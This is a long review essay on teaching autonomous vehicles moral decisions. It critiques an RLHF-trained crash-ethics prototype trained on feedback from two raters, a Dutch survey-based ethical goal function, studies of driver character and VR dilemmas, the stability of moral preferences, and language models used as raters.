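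If both cars follow the rule and decide together, the result depends on whether the rule applies to each car's separate action or to their joint plan. If it applies to separate actions, it still permits a head-on crash, because neither car's action alone guarantees one. If it applies to the joint plan, it forbids that crash, and the pedestrians die. A rule for a whole fleet could sacrifice one passenger to save two in another car of the same make, which the buyer of the first car is unlikely to expect.

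The outcomes in the table also pose a problem for RLHF. A reward model that scores A's actions without considering B's cannot give "pull left" a sensible score, since that action kills either the pedestrians or the people in both cars, depending on what B does. Raters would have to compare joint outcomes, and the policy would need a reliable forecast of B's action. M2ENet's coupled module may address part of this, but there is no mention in the abstract of a test against a vehicle trained on feedback from different people.

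Vehicles could share their plans so that others do not have to guess them. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) warns that guesses based on position and speed can make coordination fail. The American engineering body SAE has made intent sharing an optional part of its message standard, and its European counterpart ETSI is still discussing it.

Vehicles can also negotiate. In a simulation in *CoLMIN* (2026), four vehicles about to collide used language models to agree over several rounds which should stop and which should pass. Two had cleared the intersection by the seventh second. This is fast enough for a busy junction, but A has less than a second before it reaches the child.

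A fixed rule is faster, and Li and colleagues' rule, which gives priority by arrival time and breaks ties by vehicle number, is also impartial. It could settle the case in AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), where two vehicles approach a narrowing road and each claims the right of way. It would not help with the stranded pedestrians, since neither car can wait. In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk found that planners that treat driving as a game between a leader and a follower can conflict and behave dangerously. They proposed a model with a form of altruism that was less prone to such conflict.

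Yoo (2023) argues in a dissertation that regulators should allow several moral rules instead of requiring every manufacturer to use the same one. Yoo models two types of vehicle with different moral preferences as a game in which players lack full information about each other, and designs incentives that make their behaviour compatible. Allowing several rules would accommodate the regional differences that the Moral Machine found, but it would take far more testing. Ten manufacturers with ten policies would have 45 pairs to check, and crashes involving three cars would require further tests.

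## The Ethical Decision Head and the two people who trained it

The abstract for M2ENet does not identify the people who supplied its human feedback. Two raters trained the Ethical Decision Head, a smaller prototype from Stony Brook University in New York. Both came from a college population, and neither had formally studied ethical theory. Mbrice and colleagues compared the trained agent with a written codebook and found that it departed from the codebook in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that it had learned human ethics "as humans practice it", but their results could also mean that the training went wrong.

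### Two sets of answers to 200 scenarios

The prototype comes from a student project, the Automotive Ethics Lab, which Wolf Schäfer, a historian of science and technology, has led since 2020. According to Stony Brook University's *Programming Morality*, the lab's students used to put model cars on a racetrack and write rules for what a car should do when it read a bar code representing one or more people. The Ethical Decision Head replaces those rules with training.

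The team wrote 200 scenarios with unavoidable collisions, each represented by a list of 40 numbers, and set aside 40 scenarios for testing. The network has five possible actions, but the team blocked braking and accelerating, which left staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. No vehicle drove through the scenarios, even in the CARLA simulator, and the team has not yet trained the driving system that the Ethical Decision Head is meant to override.

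To develop the codebook, some team members wrote scenarios and others graded them using the draft rules. Whenever the graders disagreed, the team revised the rules or the scenario and tried again. The team did not keep statistics on how often the graders agreed. The finished codebook has two answers for each scenario. The "utilitarian" answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer is to stay on course in all 200.

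In a separate task, the two raters looked at pairs of possible outcomes and picked the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. Their judgments were supposed to reflect lay intuition rather than a theory, so there was little reason to expect their preferences to match the codebook, which records what a theory prescribes.

### Mixing the raters' scores with a safety reward

During training, each action earned a reward with two parts:

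R = 0.3 × base + 0.7 × learned

The base reward covers hard safety constraints. The learned reward comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the raters' comparisons. The team standardized this reward and limited it to between −3 and 3. A third term could directly penalize breaches of either theory, but it was off by default.

The paper gives no values for the base reward. Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each pedestrian hit, and the raters moderately prefer staying in the lane.

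| Action | Base | Learned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and hit three pedestrians | −3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Swerve left and hit one | −1 | −0.5 | −0.65 |

The agent learns to stay because a 1.5-point gap in the learned reward outweighs two lives in the base reward. It goes against the raters' preference only if the base reward for the other action is higher by more than 2.33 times the gap in the learned reward.

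The team trained agents in two modes. In Full RLHF, the policy and the reward model were trained together. The policy trained in batches of 2,048 decisions, and the team updated the reward model on 32 of the raters' comparisons after every 50 rounds. If a round means one batch, the whole run of two million decisions included only about 19 of these updates, which used about 600 comparisons, counting repeats. In Direct Supervision, the team removed the reward model and trained the policy on the simulated environment's own reward.

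### 42.5% with feedback, 90.3% without

The utilitarian agent trained with human feedback matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5%), and it never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios. When trained without feedback, the agent's accuracy peaked at 90.3%, and it swerved left about as often as the codebook required.

Some very simple policies put these figures in perspective.

| Policy | Utilitarian answers matched, out of 200 |
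|---|---|
| Always swerve left | 100 (50%) |
| Always stay | 60 (30%) |
| Always swerve right | 40 (20%) |
| Choose at random | about 67 (33%) |
| Never swerve left, otherwise always correct | 100 (50%) |

A program that always swerves left scores 50%. With only 40 test cases, the trained agent's score of 17 is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 58%, so the test cannot show whether the agent is worse than that program, let alone that it is better.

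The 90.3% also needs care because it is the highest point on a training curve, whereas the 42.5% is a test score. No whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives 90.3%, so it may be an average over several evaluations. If it comes from the training scenarios, memorization could account for part of it, because the policy network has about 44,000 adjustable weights and was trained on each of the 160 scenarios about 12,500 times. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points.

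The task is also easier than it sounds. The 40 numbers include the pedestrian count in each of the three directions, and the utilitarian answer is the direction with the fewest casualties. If the casualties equal those counts, a program could match every label, apart from ties, by comparing three numbers.

### What "self-sacrifice" could mean

Mbrice and colleagues report that the agent chose self-sacrifice over minimizing casualties in about half the scenarios, and they think this was because the raters rewarded apparent heroism. Other research makes such a preference plausible. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked people whether a car should kill a pedestrian or its own passengers. About 58% of participants who took the role of observers and had time to think chose to sacrifice two passengers to save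 one pedestrian.

The Stony Brook paper never identifies which of the three actions counts as self-sacrifice. In slides for a 2023 talk, *AV Ethics & The Plurality of Moral Theories*, Schäfer wrote that his students would program an empty vehicle to crash into a concrete barrier to spare the pedestrians. The Ethical Decision Head has no such action, unless some of the swerves lead into a barrier.

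The team's definition of the utilitarian answer creates a bigger difficulty because it counts only pedestrians. An action that killed the passengers and spared everyone outside the car would hit no pedestrians, so it would be correct under the codebook. Ties aside, every departure from the codebook means that the agent hit more pedestrians than it had to, which is hard to describe as heroism. The explanation could work if the labels also counted passengers. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the utilitarian goal as minimizing total casualties, but they don't define the labels that way.

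A simpler explanation for the figure of "about half" is that the agent never swerved left, although the codebook called for it in exactly half the scenarios. The agent therefore had to depart from the codebook at least that often, whatever the raters thought of sacrifice.

### Omission bias and the missing left turn

Mbrice and colleagues also attribute the result to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm caused by inaction. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* recounts the classic example, from the psychologists Ritov and Baron. They observed that parents often hesitate to vaccinate their children, although the disease does far more expected harm than the vaccine. Parents seem to give extra weight to harm their own action would cause.

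*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, estimates the average size of this bias at 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), though there were some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions, so raters who judge what is ethically appropriate may be especially prone to it.

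Evidence from traffic dilemmas is mixed. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) found a preference for default behaviour when the consequences were uncertain, in two studies with 1,638 participants. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), participants, some of them in virtual reality, chose which of two obstacles a car should spare. In the first of the paper's two studies, the preference for staying in the lane measured 1.4 on a scale where being female was worth 3.0 and being young 9.5. In the second it was 0.6, too small to be conclusive.

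Omission bias also doesn't fit what the Stony Brook agent did. A reluctance to act should make an agent swerve less in both directions, but this agent still swerved right. If the 40 test cases have the same mix of answers as the full set, the correct answer is left in 20, stay in 12 and right in 8. An agent that never swerves left can then match at most 20, and this one matched 17. At least five of those matches must have been swerves to the right, because staying was correct in only 12 cases. An agent that had learned to always stay would have scored about 30%.

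The absence of left turns needs explaining. Sütfeld and colleagues found no general preference for either lane in either of their studies. The two American raters may have pictured a left swerve as driving into oncoming traffic, even where the scenario had none, which would be a genuine preference but not omission bias.

A better design could have settled whether the raters preferred inaction itself. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to in the first version, but will do so unless stopped in the second. Answers count as omission bias only if they are "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?", since this means choosing inaction both times, although the deer suffers in the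 first version and dies quickly in the second.

A traffic version could show the car heading for three pedestrians with a cyclist to its left, then swap the pedestrians and the cyclist. A rater who stays on course both times prefers inaction, while one who chooses to hit the cyclist both times is minimizing casualties. The Stony Brook team reports no such pairs, and from the first scenario alone, nobody could tell whether a rater who stays on course dislikes swerving or cares more about the cyclist than about the pedestrians.

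Frank and colleagues ran this kind of check with two separate groups. In one group's scenario, staying on course killed a pedestrian and swerving killed the passenger, while the other group's scenario reversed these outcomes. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in each version, and the difference was not significant across 1,212 people. Their willingness to sacrifice the passenger therefore had little to do with inaction. Mbrice and colleagues treat "inaction or self-sacrifice" as a single preference, but when a car is heading for a pedestrian, self-sacrifice usually requires swerving.

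The general worry about biased feedback is still reasonable. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that language models showed stronger omission bias than people did. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggests that fine-tuning caused the stronger bias. Fine-tuning often includes human feedback, so raters' biases may well be one source, though other parts of fine-tuning could also be responsible.

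### Overfitting with two raters

In their discussion, Mbrice and colleagues insist that the agent's behaviour is not an artifact of model failure. But in the caption to one of their graphs, they give a different diagnosis, that the reward model was overfitting to "human preference noise". If the raters' answers were partly accidental or inconsistent and the reward model fitted the accidents, the agent did not faithfully learn anyone's ethics.

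The graph shows the learned reward levelling off while performance on the utilitarian goal keeps falling. This looks like overoptimization, a familiar problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its answers. They then optimized against the trained models and tracked the original model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how true performance in such cases usually improves at first and then drops, even as the learned reward keeps rising.

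In that experiment, the same model supplied the answers and the falling score, so the fall showed a failure to match the rater's judgments. In the Stony Brook graph, the falling line measures how well the codebook's goal was met, and the raters never endorsed that goal. The graph can't show whether the line fell because the reward model learned the raters' preferences incorrectly, or because it learned them perfectly and the raters disagreed with the codebook.

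There are other reasons to suspect overfitting. The researchers originally updated the reward model every 10 rounds, then switched to every 50 to reduce overfitting. They also had little data. If both options in a comparison came from the same scenario, the 160 training scenarios with three actions each allow only 480 different comparisons, and the paper does not report how many the raters made. By contrast, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Its models were much larger and its task far more varied, but more data generally reduces overfitting.

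On any comparison, two raters can only both prefer A, both prefer B, or split. Suppose 60% of students would favour swerving left. Two students picked at random would both oppose it 16% of the time, and the data would then show unanimous opposition. In a random panel of 100, a majority would oppose it less than 2% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say their finding is about these two people, although the abstract refers more broadly to what "humans" reward.

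Removing the feedback did not identify the cause either, because it removed the raters' preferences, any noise in their answers and the reward model all at once. The paper doesn't fully define the reward that remained, but that reward seems close to the codebook's own rule, since the agent trained on it matched the codebook so well. The 90.3% therefore shows that the policy network can learn to swerve left when the reward clearly favours it.

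Mbrice and colleagues also trained a Kantian agent, and they argue that its success rules out a fault in the training software. The agent learned to stay on course every time, which is the correct answer under the Kantian part of the codebook. But a fault that pushed agents toward staying on course in every scenario would also produce a perfect score.

The team could have learned more from simple measurements of how often the raters preferred the codebook's action, how often they agreed with each other, and how well the reward model predicted comparisons it had not seen. It could also have used Gao, Schulman and Hilton's method and replaced the two people with a program that answered every comparison according to the codebook. If an agent trained on the same number of the program's answers had learned to swerve left, the human raters would probably have caused the original result. If it had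 still never swerved left, the problem would have been the training.

### Would Kant always stay in the lane?

Under the codebook's Kantian rule, staying on course is a universal duty that prevents the vehicle from using anyone as a means to an end. Kant's principle forbids using a person "merely as a means", but that doesn't imply a car must never swerve.

In *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (Kleingeld, 2020), using someone merely as a means requires using them to achieve some goal without making this conditional on their actual consent. A bystander who diverts a trolley from five people toward one does not use that one person, because their presence contributes nothing to the rescue, and the plan would work even better if the track were empty. Pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley does use him, because the plan depends on his body.

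By this test, a car that swerves away from three pedestrians and hits a cyclist has not used the cyclist. It would have used him if it had steered into him to slow itself down before reaching the others. Kleingeld adds that an action that uses no one can still be wrong for another reason, so swerving is not necessarily permissible. But the argument does show that the ban on using people cannot by itself justify always staying on course.

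The Stony Brook paper contains two different Kantian rules. The optional reward term subtracts 100 points when the car swerves into a pedestrian and nothing when it swerves into an empty lane. The codebook requires the car to stay on course even if the next lane is empty and three people are standing ahead. Kant's principle also requires people to promote others as ends in themselves, which is hard to reconcile with running over three people when the next lane is empty.

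Schäfer had earlier described a version that required more thought. A runaway vehicle with one passenger is about to hit five pedestrians, and an empty autonomous car could ram it. The utilitarian car rams it, while the Kantian car stops and lets it continue, because ramming it would use the passenger as a mere means. It is debatable whether ramming would use the passenger in this way, but at least the answer depends on the situation.

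There are better arguments for staying in the lane that do not rely on Kant. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues from the distribution of moral and legal responsibility that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Davnall (2019) argues from braking and tyre grip that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. The Ethical Decision Head cannot do this because the team blocked the brake. That rules out what may be the best action, since braking can make a collision less severe even when it cannot prevent one.

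### Matching the raters or matching a theory

Mbrice and colleagues ask whether human feedback is the right method when the aim is to follow a particular theory. It probably isn't for their utilitarian rule, which is simple enough to program directly. Human feedback is more useful for choices that nobody can reduce to a rule.

In that case, though, agreement with the codebook is the wrong measure of success. An agent that predicted all the raters' choices would have worked perfectly by the standards of RLHF, but could still score 42.5% against the codebook. The appropriate test would use comparisons the agent had not seen, preferably from more than two people.

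A developer might want something in between, with feedback from people but without their biases. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that choosing which cognitive biases a model should keep is itself an ethical decision. To remove a preference for staying on course, a developer has to assume that killing someone by swerving is no worse than killing someone by driving straight. Utilitarians accept that, but many other people don't, and calling their view a bias does not refute it. If the two Stony Brook raters did think swerving was worse, the developers would have to decide whether to respect or overrule that view, and they couldn't settle the question with an accuracy score.

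## Asking about reasons and realistic traffic instead of victims

The Moral Machine recorded whom visitors chose to spare, but not why. A visitor who spared a child over an old man may have thought that the child was less able to get out of the way, or that the old man had already had his fair share of life. The reason matters if a vehicle is to copy the choice, because in a choice between a frail old man and a healthy teenager, the first reason favors the old man and the second favors the teenager. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) included reasons of this kind in their questions and estimated how much each one counts in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*.

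### The ethical goal function

An ethical goal function is a formula that scores an outcome by adding up its morally relevant attributes:

U(x) = Σ w_i · u_i(A_i(x))

Here x is an outcome, A_i is one of its attributes, u_i turns the level of that attribute into a number, and w_i is the attribute's weight. To find out which attributes belong in the formula, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked 100 people on campus to rate the relevance of an initial set of 11. Participants could also suggest others, which is how harm to the environment was added.

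The later study used six attributes with four levels each: environmental harm, physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's moral responsibility for the danger (from being pushed to running into the road without looking), "fair innings" (how much of a full life the victim has already had) and the legality of the vehicle's action. The 89 participants came from a Dutch university campus. Most were students, 80% were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car.

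Each participant answered 24 tasks drawn from a pool of 30. Each task described two actions, A and B, in words and offered the status quo as a third answer, labelled "no choice". Only 3.4% of answers were "no choice". Inaction was far more popular with Paulo's participants, but they saw it presented as an impartial rule.

In a pilot, participants always chose a minor injury or none over death or severe injury, so the researchers made that a fixed rule. The weights apply only to choices between options in the same severity group. No task in the main study set one group against the other, so the study could not test the rule.

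### From weights to a prediction

To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options:

P(choose j) = exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k)

V_j is the sum of option j's weights plus a constant for that option. The table gives the change in score from one level of an attribute to another, since only these differences matter, calculated from the weights that Gros and colleagues published. "Critical" tasks involved severe injury or death.

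| Change | Critical tasks | Non-critical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury to death | −1.15 | n/a |
| No injury to minor injury | n/a | −1.12 |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
| Victim fully responsible to not responsible | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Victim over 80 to a child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legal action to severe violation | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Minimal to high environmental harm | −0.60 | −0.66 |

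Suppose a child runs into the road without looking. The vehicle can stay in its lane and kill the child (A), or drive on the wrong side of the road and severely injure a 60-year-old on a crossing (B).

| | A: stay in lane | B: wrong side of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.70 | 0.45 |
| Psychological harm (severe trauma) | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| Moral responsibility | 0 | −1.89 |
| Fair innings | −1.30 | −0.33 |
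| Legality | 0 | −1.87 |
| Environmental harm (minimal) | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 2.44 | 2.15 |
| **Total** | **−1.10** | **−3.03** |

"No choice" has a fixed total of −4.60. The exponentials of the three totals are 0.333, 0.048 and 0.010, so the model predicts that 85% of people would choose A, 12% B and 3% neither. A vehicle that always chose the option with the highest total would choose A, which kills the child.

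It is hard to believe that 85% of these students would want that. When the researchers asked which attributes a vehicle should always consider, every participant named physical harm, but only 13% named legality, and 21% said legality should never count. Several participants also said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child, which a formula that simply adds the attributes cannot express.

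The individual weights are also uncertain. The critical model has 23 parameters, but the pool contained only 12 critical tasks, which give 12 splits between A and B and a few refusals. Many different sets of weights would fit these data almost equally well. In the published set, a moderate traffic violation is penalized less than a minor one (−1.24 against −1.71), which probably reflects the shortage of tasks more than people's moral views.

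### What 63.8% accuracy means

Gros and colleagues tested the model on answers they had held back, and it predicted 63.8% of them correctly. They left out the third possible answer, "no choice", and made the model pick A or B, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the "no choice" answers were included and counted as errors, the model would score about 61.6% and a coin toss between A and B about 48%.

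Disagreement among the participants limits how high the score could go. The researchers measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more than chance and 1 means they always agree. If A and B were about equally popular overall, two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer to a task about 65% of the time, and a model that always named the majority's choice would be right at most 77% of the time. The goal function therefore gained 14 percentage points over guessing, out of a possible 27 or so.

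That is a respectable start for a simple formula, but it doesn't show that the weights in the tables are reliable. Before the test, the researchers dropped or merged the attribute levels whose effects were hardest to separate, leaving about 14 parameters in each model. They also appear to have held back individual answers rather than whole tasks, so the model had already been fitted to other people's answers to the same 30 tasks, which is an easier test than predicting answers to a new dilemma.

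### Letting society revise the weights

Gros and colleagues don't expect the first set of weights to be right. They propose a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop made of four linked loops. The design loop turns public answers into rules for the vehicle. The governance loop keeps those rules within legal and moral limits, the development loop builds and checks the system, and the operation loop adapts it in use and sends feedback to the other three.

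The researchers plan to first show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, such as which attribute decided the outcome. If people keep objecting to decisions about legality, for example, the designers could change its weight, let it interact with other attributes or add a new attribute. Other countries could run the same experiment to derive their own weights.

This would supply the review step that a reward model trained on raw answers lacks. The public could also check a handful of weights by working through examples like the one above. But the loop is still a plan, and it needs a rule for when an objection should change how the vehicle decides. In the team's earlier paper, a governing body appoints people to represent society's values. If those people disagree as much as the students did, the body will still have to decide whose objections count.

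### The driver's character and the school run

Eighteen of the 30 Dutch tasks involved at most a minor injury, which is already closer to ordinary driving than the Moral Machine. Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University want to drop the trolley format altogether. According to NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the 'Trolley Problem'*, they object that trolley cases leave out the driver's character and intentions, as well as everyday decisions such as whether to speed, run a red light or pull over for an ambulance. Those decisions matter partly because they cause emergencies. A driver who runs a red light at 20 miles an hour over the limit may then have to choose between colliding and swerving into traffic.

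The researchers build on the agent, deed and consequences model, according to which people judge conduct by who did it, what they did and how it turned out. In one scenario, a parent drives a child to school. The parent is caring or abusive, brakes at a yellow light or runs the red, and arrives on time or has an accident. These options combine into eight versions, and participants rate the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10.

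*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this kind. In the first, 457 professional ethicists each rated two versions of a story, which about half read and the others watched as a computer-generated video. In the second, 146 students each rated 15 clips in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points each good feature added to the rating.

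| Feature | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver, not bad | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeys the rule, not breaks it | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision, not a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

*The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable.*

Character had a clear effect in all three settings, and the largest effect whenever people watched the scene. The effect was large partly because the scripts make the bad driver an abusive parent or a man who is violent to a stray dog. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest subtler versions. They also note that all the drivers were human. A self-driving car has no character, but they think people might read its acceleration, braking and courtesy at junctions as signs of one.

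Developers would find the character ratings hard to use in any case, because a car at a yellow light can stop or go whether the parent on board is kind or cruel. The ratings for obeying the rule bear directly on that choice, but they changed sign between text and video. A reward model trained on the ethicists' text ratings would learn to favor breaking the rule, while one trained on the video ratings would learn to favor obeying it. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation. Readers may have excused a small violation that looked worse on screen, but an earlier study with the same texts and similar participants had not found the reversal.

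Ethicists who favoured virtue, duty or good outcomes showed no detectable difference in how they responded to the three features. Designs that weigh ethical theories against each other may therefore have fewer disagreements to resolve in ordinary traffic than in a crash. Students who favoured duty rated rule-breaking slightly higher than rule-following, but this may be because of the choice of clips. The researchers left out the versions in which all three features were good or all three were bad, so two out of three law-abiding drivers were bad people, compared with one out of three rule-breakers.

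### What people do in a virtual car

All these studies collect people's judgments. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* distinguishes such studies from studies of moral action, which look at what people do in a given situation. Researchers cannot stage a fatal crash, so they put people in virtual reality.

Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found some wide gaps between what people say about moral dilemmas and what they do in virtual reality. The widest gaps were in the dilemma of whether to push a large man off a footbridge to save five people. In one experiment with 40 participants, 20% of those who read the story called pushing him acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of those who faced the scene in virtual reality pushed him. The gap was smaller when another 40 people answered ordinary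 trolley dilemmas in both forms, with 76% choosing to save the larger group on paper and 95% in virtual reality.

The driving studies in the review are more varied.

| Participants | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 189 | Driver can die to save pedestrians | 70% sacrificed themselves for five to seven people |
| 15 | Driver, or passenger in a self-driving car | Nobody sacrificed themselves |
| 60 | Driver or pedestrian dies on a mountain road | Most sacrificed themselves, more often with 5 seconds to decide than with 30 |
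| 32 | Two seconds to react in poor visibility | 43% avoided five people by hitting one, and 62.5% avoided five when the other path was empty |

In the study of 189 people, about nine in ten choices saved a child over an adult or an elderly person, while about three in four choices on the Moral Machine spared the young. Virtual reality may have little to do with the difference, because Moral Machine visitors had other features to weigh against age.

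Sütfeld and colleagues made the comparison properly by giving people similar traffic dilemmas in different forms. Across two studies with 85 and 93 participants, they varied whether the scene was described in text or shown as a naturalistic 3D road, whether people saw it in a headset or on a screen, and how long they had to answer. The form of the scene and the type of display barely affected people's choices, but time pressure made them somewhat less likely to minimize harm.

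The footbridge experiments probably show a wider gap because they change the question as well as the medium. They compare judging whether an act is acceptable with deciding whether to do it, whereas Sütfeld's participants always had to choose whom to hit. The gap may also be wider because seeing the victims makes their deaths count for more, but participants pushed no more often when researchers made the deaths on the track more visible and audible.

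Behavior in virtual reality is also limited evidence of what people want. Sacrificing oneself in a headset carries no real risk. In the two-second experiment, more than a third of the drivers hit five people although the other path was empty. Eye tracking suggests that they had hardly looked to either side, so their choice doesn't show a preference. People's considered answers are a better guide than their reactions in an emergency, because a vehicle trained to imitate those reactions would learn drivers' mistakes along with their values.

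Drivers also copy each other. In four studies with 94 to 276 participants each, people became more willing to minimize total harm when they saw others doing so. A survey that shows people how others answered, as the Moral Machine did after each session, could therefore influence the answers of anyone who takes it again.

### The same question a few days later

Some of the Dutch students said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. Gros and colleagues saw a sign of careful attention in the fact that participants switched between A and B on 55.82% of consecutive tasks, but someone tossing a coin would switch about half the time. A better check is to repeat a question and see whether the answer stays the same.

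*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did this with a different life-and-death choice, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its 404 participants completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), asked fewer than 50 people the same questions in ten sessions.

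On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent on the easiest questions, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. At a rate of 20%, two answers by the same person to the same question will differ about a third of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32), and even a perfect model of that person would be wrong on one answer in five. The real rates may be higher, because the 404 participants were those, out of about 1,400 who started the study, who kept coming back and passed every attention check.

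Random slips mostly cancel out in a large survey, but not when a prototype learns from two raters. Some of the changes weren't random, though, because many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone and need to ask them for their reasons.

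For the least stable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate over time. This is a problem for any feedback loop, because if the public's answers shift between two rounds, designers have to decide whether values have changed before they change the vehicles. It also means that tests of AI against human answers have a changing standard, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. The evidence on stability here comes from questions about kidney allocation, and answers about traffic could be more or less stable. But harder questions produced less stable answers, and that pattern seems likely to carry over to traffic dilemmas, which are hard by design.

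### Asking the people who build the vehicles

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts about two cases. Of these experts, 33 had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles and three worked for regulatory bodies. In the first case, a vehicle rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the vehicle, which can either crash and kill its occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed the details, such as by adding people or moving a pedestrian to the wrong side of the road, and asked whether the expert's answer was still the same.

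Six experts avoided the question, including one who said the vehicle should toss a coin if it could not tell the pedestrians apart. Of the other 40, 13 kept both answers, 16 changed at least one, and 11 wavered without committing, so people who design, test or regulate these vehicles don't seem sure of their answers either.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives. Ten stressed the rules of the road, and ten stressed who was responsible for the danger. Five thought that a victim's character or value to society should count, and three would protect the occupant whatever the details. The order is similar among lay people, since Moral Machine visitors also put saving more lives ahead of sparing people who were crossing legally. The comparison is rough, because Milford and colleagues counted the reasons experts gave in conversation, and each expert faced different follow-up questions.

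The two groups differ more over the occupant. Moral Machine visitors only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Eight experts insisted that the occupant must bear the risk, however many people were on board, because the occupant had chosen to travel and the person on the pavement had not. One applied this even to children, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them. The Moral Machine could not bring out this argument because its visitors chose between pictures without being asked for their reasons.

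Some experts also gave practical reasons that a survey of laypeople would miss. One argued for steering toward a single pedestrian and away from a group because a group's movements are harder to predict. The same choice could come from a preference for saving more lives, but this expert's reason would no longer apply if the software got better at prediction.

### Which changes to the question matter most

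Preferences shifted most when the permitted answers changed. Bigman and Gray added an option to treat women and men equally, which almost eliminated the preference for saving women over men. Neither using a headset nor changing the participants had as large an effect.

The format matters next most, at least in everyday traffic, where ethicists reversed their view of rule-breaking after a switch from text to video. The same switch made very little difference in crash dilemmas, where people have to choose between victims whose features are spelled out. Who answers also seems to matter less than the question. Ethicists watching a video and students in front of a 360-degree screen gave character a similar weight, and vehicle experts shared the public's concern for numbers and rules.

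None of these studies compared how the same people respond to the same crash when choosing between victims and when choosing between reasons, so the effect of the Dutch method alone is unknown. A team with a limited budget should run that comparison and test several lists of permitted answers before paying for virtual reality.

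## Language models in place of human raters

Two people trained the Ethical Decision Head, and 89 answered the Dutch survey. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could answer far more questions than either group. Chatbot developers already use one model's comparisons to train another, a variant of RLHF known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A vehicle developer could likewise train the reward model on pairwise comparisons made by a language model instead of people.

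Language models are attractive as raters mostly because they are cheaper and faster than people. Judging 13,000 dilemmas at ten seconds each would take one person 36 hours, and a developer would need many such people. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), several models answered a large set of moral dilemmas unrelated to traffic for about $200 in total. A developer could also have a model rate scenes that no survey included, such as a wheelchair user on the pavement, instead of relying on the reward model to extrapolate.

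### Distance from the human average

Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology has tested language models on Moral Machine dilemmas since 2023. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. According to the summary in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, the models' choices broadly matched people's in sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but the preferences differed greatly in strength. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), which Takemoto wrote with Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad, extended the test to 52 models. Larger open models had preferences closer to people's, but newer versions of a model were not reliably closer.

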